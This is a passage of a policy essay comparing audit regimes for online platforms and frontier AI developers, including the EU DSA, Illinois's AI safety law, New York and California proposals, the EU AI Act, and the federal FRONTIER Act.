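Auditors who can't reach a conclusion issue a disclaimer of opinion. The Commission was formally investigating seven of the audited services during the first round. KPMG found that auditors withheld an opinion on some obligations for all seven, and an overall opinion for two. *Compact*'s count of 18 negative reports appears to include those two. The Commission's investigations also limited the overall conclusions in the second round.

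Auditors understandably declined to judge matters that the Commission was about to decide. Because the Commission usually investigates serious suspected failings, readers learned least from the reports about some of the most important questions. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* criticises "illegitimate audit gaps" and auditors' reluctance to interpret the law.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), most first-round audit opinions on these duties were positive or positive with comments, only X received a negative one, and auditors issued disclaimers for four providers. The auditors mainly checked whether a platform had documented its risk assessment, linked each risk to a remedy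 and kept the required paperwork, all of which a platform could do well while overlooking its most dangerous feature.

Shared professional standards did not solve this problem. Seventeen of the 19 first-round reports followed ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, but KPMG still found that interpretations of Articles 34 and 35 varied between platforms. An assurance standard sets out how an auditor should gather evidence and report a conclusion, but it does not define how much harm to children a video site may tolerate.

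In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, for poor advertising transparency and a verification badge that misled users. It also accepted binding commitments from TikTok on advertising. The audits probably did not prompt the case against X, since the Commission opened it in December 2023 and issued preliminary findings in July 2024, months before any platform published an audit. But the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so platforms have reason to take a negative audit seriously.

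### Illinois requires audits from 2028

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315 while it was a bill.

The law applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These criteria leave much less room for interpretation than New York City's test for hiring tools, although outsiders can only estimate how much computation a developer has used. From 2028, each of these companies must publish and comply with a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in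 a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It isn't clear whether "financial interest" would include a joint business like the one Accenture has with Anthropic. A developer could replace a strict auditor after a year, and it could keep a lenient one indefinitely because the audit provisions don't require rotation.

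Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This is a clear improvement on New York City's rules. But the developer can forbid auditors from taking notes or copying documents, and an auditor without notes may struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy too, and if they ask to see the report, the law again promises them access "with redactions". The officials who enforce the law may therefore know less than the auditor, whereas European regulators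 receive the complete report. (The Act also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected the state to obtain some.)

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue, while a 6 per cent fine like the EU's would be $30 million.

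Auditors also largely check whether a developer followed its own framework. The Act lists ten subjects that the framework must address, but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. If a framework promises a yearly test of whether models can help with biological weapons, a developer that runs the test has complied, even if its models improve so fast that the results are out of date within a month. Audits of online platforms that set their own benchmarks have the same problem.

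A developer can still fail such an audit, because auditors can check whether it ran the particular tests it promised to run. Companies could respond by making their promises too vague to check.

### Proposals in New York and California

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

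In May 2026, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to add yearly outside verification to the RAISE Act. In his memo, reproduced with the bill in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, he argues that companies must follow their safety plans but "no mechanism exists to verify that they are actually doing so". The bill was still in committee when Smith Moses summarised it.

Besides compliance, the verifier would examine which parts of the framework were too vague to assess, whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements matched the findings. Officials could inspect the unredacted report. The verifier would publish its own summary within 60 days, so the developer wouldn't be the only one describing the results. The public would not get the full report because the bill exempts it from the state's freedom-of-information law.

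Until 2029, developers could hire any verifier that has no financial stake in them. After that, they would have to choose one accredited by the state. The state could also bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for a period after leaving the verifier. These rules would exclude unqualified verifiers, but developers would still choose and pay their verifiers.

California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm. This would have given developers an incentive to seek the most lenient certifier, and a mistaken certificate could have made it harder for victims to win compensation.

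AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would accept reports of auditor misconduct. This could help customers avoid bad auditors, a problem Local Law 144 does little to address, but it would not require any developer to hire an auditor. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether and how to license independent verifiers, according to a July briefing by DLA Piper (2026).

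### External evaluation and the Commission's powers in the EU

The EU's AI Act does not require a yearly outside audit of frontier developers. But developers can show that they comply with some of its duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for systemic risks.

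Developers can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one already assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it could give developers a reason to search half-heartedly. The developer chooses the evaluator and sends the results to the Commission's AI Office in its own report on the model. Under the code, developers need to publish summaries only where doing so helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

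The Commission has also had its own enforcement powers since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

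When the Commission uses these powers, the developer no longer chooses the reviewer or decides what the reviewer may see. But the evaluations are not routine, and a developer could go for years without one. The Commission may order one when documents aren't enough to determine whether a developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

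### Licensed verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would go further than Illinois. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would combine two kinds of audit and have the Commerce Department oversee them.

The first is a yearly compliance audit, worded much like the one in the Illinois law. It would apply to frontier model developers that, over 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. The bill adds a right of access to staff and computer systems, which the Illinois law does not mention. It would also create a public list of registered large developers, so that outsiders could see whose audit was missing.

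The rules on redaction are less clear. Under the clause on compliance audits, the Commerce Department gets a redacted report, but another clause requires developers to send it an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication. If that requirement covers audit reports, the bill would close one of the main gaps in the Illinois law.

The second kind of audit would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the department. It would assess whether the developer followed its own plan and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate, including for models used only inside the company. This addresses the problem of developers writing the standards they are audited against.

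The procedure would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the department and the developer simultaneously, so the developer can't negotiate changes to a finding before officials see it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will respond to the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
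4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

The verifier would have to describe any material limits on its access, and officials could challenge excessive redactions. The department could order an extra assessment after a serious incident. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of serious incident, including loss of control of a model, require no harm. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger a mandatory report under California's law, which defines incidents more narrowly.

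The test of adequacy is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring benefits worth $100 billion but could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion passes if the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent. With present methods, one competent verifier could easily put that chance at 0.5 per cent and approve the model, while another put it at 2 per cent and rejected it.

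The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, and the bill doesn't introduce pooled payment. But the department would license only organisations independent of the AI industry. It would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would make leniency riskier and give verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, perhaps including trivial ones. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would make the work less frightening to take on but remove one reason to be careful.

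Under the bill, a developer that denied access to an auditor or failed to respond to a report could be fined up to $1 million a day, but one that rejected a recommendation would only have to say so, unless later regulations required the correction. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then order the developer to stop developing or using the model.

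This leaves a wide gap between publishing a criticism and stopping a model in an emergency. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside audits in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The bill would legally require companies to get the outside assessments they have so far only promised, as in the voluntary White House Accord. But it was still before House committees in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, the full House had not voted on any of the 11 AI bills that its committees had approved over the summer (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

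### The laws side by side

The table leaves out SB 813 and AB 1405, neither of which would oblige a developer to have an audit.

| Law or proposal | Who picks and pays | Guaranteed access | What the public sees | Who can act on a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer or software seller | Left to the auditor and client | Summary with impact ratios | Nobody under this law; the city fines missing audits and notices |
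| EU, Digital Services Act | Platform | Data, premises and answers to questions | Report without confidential information | European Commission |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Necessary materials | Summary and redacted report | State attorney general, who receives the redacted report |
| New York State bill | Developer; accredited verifiers only from 2029 | Necessary materials, with details set by the state | Verifier's summary | State attorney general, who can inspect the full report |
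| EU code of practice | Developer | Adequate access for the evaluation | Summary, where needed | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations | Commission picks | Interfaces and source code | No automatic publication | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Materials, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report | Federal attorney general and participating states |
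| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer, from licensed organisations | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | Summary and redacted report, with redactions open to challenge | Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |

Almost every law lets the audited company choose its auditor. Legislators have made more progress on access. The frontier AI laws and bills also rely on measures of size, which are harder to dispute than the role of a hiring tool. The main differences are in how much enforcement officials can see and whether the auditor may judge the company's safety plan itself.

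### The case against mandatory audits

Some critics think governments would be requiring audits that nobody yet knows how to do. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's plan for federal regulation and concluded that its most important requirements, including outside audits, rely on methods and documents that "do not yet exist". The plan presents its obligations as a list, but some can't be met until others have been. Goyal and colleagues also cite research that identifies the lack of clear standards for an effective audit as a challenge.

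Local Law 144 avoided this difficulty by requiring a simple calculation long used in employment law. Frontier AI has no equivalent, and a law that specified one too early could leave auditors measuring the wrong thing for years. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would license verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers would propose their own methods and update them. But the Commerce Department would still have to decide whether those methods were adequate, and the bill gives it 180 days to write the licensing rules.

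Auditors are also in short supply. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred full-time evaluators. If six developers each needed a team of 20 all year, they would occupy 120 of them, leaving fewer for voluntary evaluations and government institutes. Accounting and consulting firms could hire more people, but those people might be better at checking documents than at finding hidden faults in a model.

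Illinois has given the market for auditors until 2028 to grow. The FRONTIER Act would start its stricter audits up to a year after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. Developers then might not have to hire an unqualified verifier, but if nobody obtained a licence, the audit requirement would never take effect. A sole licensed verifier could also be hard to replace, even if it did poor work. The bill partly addresses this by letting verifiers subcontract to specialists and requiring yearly reports to Congress on competition and independence in the market.

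Experience with online platforms best supports the objection that audits become compliance for show. Companies produced risk assessments and auditors checked the paperwork, often without judging whether the platform was safe. A mandatory audit of a frontier developer could likewise become an expensive review of documents. It might also displace better work, if a developer that now lets METR examine its models decided that the mandatory audit was enough.

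Unless the law requires audits, however, a developer can stop inviting outsiders whenever their findings become inconvenient, and the least careful companies may never invite them. According to Gounardes' memo, companies may also cut corners because they believe their competitors are doing so. Auditing all of them could reduce that suspicion if the results were credible.

The objections are weaker against audits of concrete promises. An auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether senior staff saw the results before approving a release, and whether the company reported its incidents. These checks depend more on access to records and people than on new science. Judging whether a safety plan is good enough is harder. Legislators could require auditors to do so later, once they have shown that they can reach similar conclusions about the same model.
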